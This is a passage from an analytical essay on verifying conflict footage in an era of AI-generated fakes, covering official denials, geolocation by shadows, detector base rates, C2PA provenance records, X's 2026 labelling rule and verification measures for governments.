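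To stop the public or an ally from reacting, the government also has to issue a denial that people believe. In March 2026, after rumours spread that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed Netanyahu, he posted a video of himself drinking coffee in a café. Users ran the video through Hive, a commercial detection tool, which gave a 96.9% probability that it was AI-generated. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports that other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was authentic. Somebody had apparently applied a filter that blurred the background slightly. Other tools classified the video as genuine, according to Oman Observer's *What's real anymore?*, but people who wanted to believe that Netanyahu was dead could cite Hive's result.

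Governments also weaken their own denials by posting fakes. In June 2025 Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, and its foreign minister posted a clip that appeared to show a precise strike blowing apart the entrance gates. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the clip was probably AI-generated, since it contained still images of the gates from a 2021 article. A call to anyone in the area would have confirmed an attack, but the clip gave a false impression of precision, because the real bombs did considerable damage beyond their target.

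The clip was on social media within minutes of the strike, according to CBS News' *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say*, and the BBC and Sky News shared it at once. During the same war, Iranian state television broadcast AI-generated pictures of Israeli fighter jets that Iran had supposedly shot down. Trump's Kharg post is in the same category. Other governments learn nothing from a government's denial of a damaging story if it would deny the story whether or not it was true.

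### Open-source verification

People who can't call the unit have to start from the footage. Analysts usually begin with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture and can expose an old clip in minutes. Tuquero describes a photograph that supposedly showed Hezbollah fighters capturing towns in northern Israel in 2026. A reverse image search traced it to a military exercise in May 2023.

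If the search finds nothing, analysts try to geolocate the clip by matching its buildings, road junctions and hills to satellite images and street-level photographs. They can then work out the time of day from shadows:

tan(height of the sun in degrees) = height of an object / length of its shadow

If a 3-metre post casts a 4-metre shadow, the sun is about 37 degrees above the horizon. At a known place and date, the sun reaches that height once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the direction of the shadow shows which. On a spring morning in Tehran, a 5% error in measuring the shadow would change the estimated time by less than ten minutes.

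AI weakens geolocation because a generator can start from a real picture, as in the crisis fakes that Liang and colleagues made. An analyst would geolocate such a clip correctly but learn only where the original picture was taken. The Russian flag videos that Bern describes also show real places. Shadows can still help expose a fake, for example when a forger starts from an afternoon photograph but claims that the attack happened at dawn.

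A second recording by someone else is much better evidence. On 1 March 2026 a photographer took pictures of victims after a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran, and a user on X claimed that the pictures were AI-generated. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) points out that a second photographer had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position. Tuquero advises readers to be suspicious if an event with many witnesses was recorded from only one angle. That advice works badly in a blackout. Iran had cut internet connections to about 1% of their normal level, so many real events will have left only one video, or none.

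Satellite images can show whether a building is still standing, but forgers now fabricate those too, so analysts need to get them directly from the company that operates the satellite.

Analysts warned during 2026 that this work was becoming harder. Tal Hagin, an open-source analyst based in Israel, told Tuquero that fabrications were becoming harder for seasoned experts to identify, and anlen and Alimardani cite his view that the volume had outpaced even professional newsrooms. ORF Middle East's *Deepfakes Across the Gulf* estimates that the response to fakes of Iranian strikes on Gulf landmarks took days rather than hours. In the first hour, then, open-source work is good at exposing old clips but much less reliable for new ones.

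### Detection software and the base rate

Detection software looks for traces that a generator leaves in a video. Some programs examine fine noise in each frame, others examine how the picture changes between frames, and newer ones use language models that can also check whether the scene makes sense. These programs return results in seconds, and several are available to anyone online.

A detector can be accurate and still produce many misleading flags. Suppose analysts receive 1,000 clips, of which 900 are genuine, and use a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine clips. It will flag 90 of the 100 fakes and 90 of the 900 genuine clips, so only half of the flagged clips are fake. The detector is better at clearing clips, since only 10 of the 820 it doesn't flag are fake.

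To interpret a detector's result, an analyst needs some idea of how common fakes are that day, which matters as much as the detector's accuracy. If 900 of the 1,000 clips were fake, the same detector would flag 810 fakes and 10 genuine clips, so almost 99% of its flags would be right. But it would also pass 90 fakes and 90 genuine clips, so a clip it passed would be as likely to be fake as genuine.

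Real detectors do far worse than this on war footage that has circulated online. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, tested 18 of them on 10,000 videos, including scenes of war, crime and disaster. They compressed each video between one and twenty times to mimic reposting across platforms. With each detector set to flag only 1% of genuine clips, the best one caught 14% of the fakes. Applied to the 1,000 clips above, it would flag 14 of the 100 fakes and 9 genuine clips. Another detector, D3, caught 74% of fakes at its normal setting but also flagged 44% of genuine videos. It would flag 74 fakes and 395 genuine clips, so about 16% of its flags would be right.

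Compression from reposting explains part of the failure. Liu and colleagues measured how often a detector ranks a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine video, where 50% is guessing. The detector that caught the most fakes at the strict setting scored 93% before any reposting and close to 50% after five rounds. Ordinary phone footage causes other errors, because a camera refocusing or a grainy night scene can look AI-generated. D3's rate of false alarms rose by 39 percentage points on such videos. Detectors built on language models instead missed more fakes in war and disaster scenes, where one of the best of them caught only about a third as many as elsewhere. Liu and colleagues suggest that real footage of these events is also chaotic and of poor quality, so the fakes look plausible.

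Liang and colleagues found a similar drop in detection when they imitated sharing on social media by recompressing their videos, shrinking them, dropping frames and adding a news badge. Detectors trained specifically on AI video caught an average of 46.0% of the fakes before these changes and 1.4% after.

Some developers report better results. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) describes a detector that still scored above 92% on the ranking measure after strong compression, and *Revealing Artifacts via Noise Amplification* (2026) describes one that kept 74% accuracy. Those tests compressed the videos without sending them through a chain of platforms, so the videos were closer to what an intelligence service would get from its own source than to a clip from a phone. The results do suggest that a service should test any early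 copy of a file it obtains.

Commercial tools also vary widely on still pictures. Blachez and colleagues gave five of them 15 genuine photographs from the Iran war. The tools wrongly flagged 13% on average, though two flagged none and one flagged 40%. Sightengine, one of the two that flagged none, recognised only 5 of 15 photographs that the testers had altered with AI to change their meaning. At least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images tested. With only 15 photographs of each kind, a larger test could easily rank the tools differently, but they would probably still disagree.

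Forgers can also fake the output of a detector. The user who attacked the Niloofar Square photographs posted coloured "heatmaps" that supposedly showed signs of AI, but specialists who examined the heatmaps thought they were fabricated. In another case, an account ran a forensic test on a screenshot of an Instagram post and declared a New York Times photograph of a Tehran crowd false, in a thread that got more than 600,000 views. A minister's office that receives such an image should ask for the original file and run the test again, which takes minutes.

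### Provenance records

A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that states where the file came from and how it was edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. A camera that supports it computes a short fingerprint of each picture and signs it with a secret key. Editing software can add its own signed entry. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint in seconds, and it won't match if someone changed the picture without recording the change.

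A signed record mainly helps people who want to prove that a file is genuine. The first Niloofar Square photographer, Erfan Kouchari, answered his accusers by posting the original pictures beside his edited ones, but he predicted that even the raw files would not persuade them. A signed record would probably not have persuaded them either, but it would have given an editor or a foreign ministry a quick answer. anlen and Alimardani suggest that photo agencies could start by requiring such records from their photographers.

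The standard can't show whether a file without a record is genuine. If 2% of genuine war videos carry a record and no fakes do, a viewer who thinks a clip has an even chance of being genuine should lower that chance only to 49.5% on finding no record. If 95% of genuine videos carried one, a missing record would lower the chance to about 5%. Missing records would then be a useful warning, but a villager's genuine video of a massacre would also look fake if it was filmed on a phone too old to add a record.

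Adoption is far from that level. *Briefing* (Silverman and Mantzarlis, 2026) cites an audit of AI labels which found that companies apply such data unevenly and platforms detect it inconsistently. A signature is meant to show that an image came from the camera, but it doesn't show that the caption is true. A camera will also sign a staged scene or a photograph of a screen. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture it had not taken. Witnesses in repressive states may fear that a record will help the police find them. WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights, promotes human rights standards within the coalition.

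Some AI generators mark their own output. Google's tools embed an invisible watermark called SynthID, and anyone can ask Google's Gemini chatbot to check an image for it. Finding the watermark is strong evidence that Google's AI made or edited the image, but its absence is little evidence that the image is real, because the forger may have used another company's tool or an open-weights model.

### Platform rules and X's 2026 policy

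On 3 March 2026 X said it would suspend creators from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing it, and permanently if they did it again. It would identify the videos through Community Notes or data embedded in the files. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) notes that the rule applied only to creators in the programme, and 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI Generated War Footage* (2026) that accounts could still share such videos. The rule could therefore help in the first hour of a crisis only by deterring people in advance.

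Silverman and Mantzarlis looked at Community Notes on AI images and videos of the Iran war published up to the night before the announcement. They found 11 posts with displayed notes and 36 million views in total. Another 38 posts, with 47 million views, had notes that X never displayed, because it shows a note only when raters who usually disagree agree that it is helpful. If X acts only on displayed notes, the rule would have reached posts with about 43% of the views. It would also have missed old clips and video game footage.

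There is little evidence that the rule changed what people posted, and nobody has compared the number of unlabelled fakes before and after it. Joe Bodnar, a researcher at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, said nearly two weeks later that the feeds he monitored were still flooded with AI-generated war content, according to Arab News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026). X didn't answer when reporters asked how many accounts had lost their payments. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, said X had found one man in Pakistan running 31 hacked accounts that posted AI war videos. The Express Tribune's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos* (2026) quotes him as saying the accounts had taken names like "Iran War Monitor" on 27 February, the day before the war began. Removing one operator of that kind may do more good than many suspensions.

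The rule's future is also uncertain. In August X announced that it was replacing the revenue-sharing programme with one that pays for original content. Pavithran's *New rules revealed* repeats the March rule but describes its penalty as suspension from the old programme. According to X's *Original Content Rewards Program*, creators in the new programme must comply with the platform's monetisation standards, but it is unclear what happens to someone who posts an unlabelled fake.

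### Measures for governments

A leader who wants to ask an adversary about a clip has to know who is answering. In mid-2025 an impostor imitating the voice and writing style of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers on the messaging app Signal. Governments that already have hotlines could sign each message with keys exchanged in peacetime. Governments without diplomatic relations, such as the United States and Iran, could exchange keys through a third country. This is cheap, and it would have let either side ask about Kharg within minutes. But a government can still lie in an authenticated message, and the line doesn't help if nobody uses it, as happened when India's missile landed in Pakistan in 2022.

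A stricter measure would keep public media out of the assessment of a nuclear alarm. Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke (2020), in *What Can Be Done to Minimize the Effects of the Global Information Ecosystem*, contrast the vetted information that Cold War leaders received with the unverified material that reaches leaders now. In the earlier example, a video that a leader trusted too much raised the probability of a nuclear attack from 1% to 47%. Officers could record what the sensors show before anyone looks at the news. But a complete ban would exclude useful information, such as a public announcement of a missile test. It would be better to let officers extend a check because of public media, but never shorten one.

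Governments could also require two independent sources before using force. Suppose each source detects 90% of real attacks and reports an attack 5% of the time when there is none, and their errors are unrelated. The table shows the results under different rules.

| Rule | Real attacks missed | Times a false report gets through |
|---|---|---|
| One source is enough | 10% | 5% |
| Both of two sources must agree | 19% | 0.25% |
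| Any two of three sources must agree | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Requiring two sources to agree when only two are available nearly doubles the chance of missing a real attack. A third source reduces both missed attacks and false alarms, so a government that adopts the rule should first invest in another source. The figures also assume that the sources are independent. If two sources relied on the same clip half the time and were otherwise unrelated, false reports would get past both about 2.6% of the time, ten times as often as in the table. The rule should not apply to a unit defending itself under fire. It also needs a time limit, because one party can keep withholding agreement, as happened with the shared veto at Srebrenica.

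Training would show whether staffs follow such rules under pressure. NATO Allied Command Transformation said in *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept* (2024) that NATO's concept for defending against manipulation would inform future war games. Exercises should mix planted fakes with genuine footage, and organisers should record when staff accept fakes, when they reject genuine footage, and how long each decision takes. Staff who see only fakes will learn to dismiss everything, which would score well in an exercise but fail in a real attack. The fakes also have to stay inside the exercise, which did not happen with the American test scenario of November 1979.

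### Checking takes time too

An adversary can delay careful checking by sending analysts more clips than they can handle. Suppose ten analysts each need 20 minutes per clip, so together they check 30 an hour. One high-end graphics processor can produce about 20 clips an hour, so a forger with two, which a small company could afford, could send about 40. After six hours, 60 clips would be waiting, and a genuine video of an attack that arrived then would wait two hours for an analyst.

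Analysts can check events instead of individual clips. If a hundred videos show the same ship burning, one call to the ship is enough to find out whether it is on fire. Analysts can then spend their time on clips that would change a decision if they were true, and leave the rest to journalists.

A forger could respond by inventing fifty different attacks in one night. Regular reports from ships and bases would help, because the staff would already know that most of the units were safe when the clips appeared. But frequent radio reports can give away a ship's position, so navies will not always want them. Reports also don't help if the adversary can jam the radio. The same adversary could then produce both a clip of a burning ship and an hour of silence from that ship, which would look like two separate sources.

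For such cases, a government needs to decide beforehand how long a check may last and what it will do if time runs out. For example, it might send another ship to look, which could provide new evidence and would leave the government free to change its mind.
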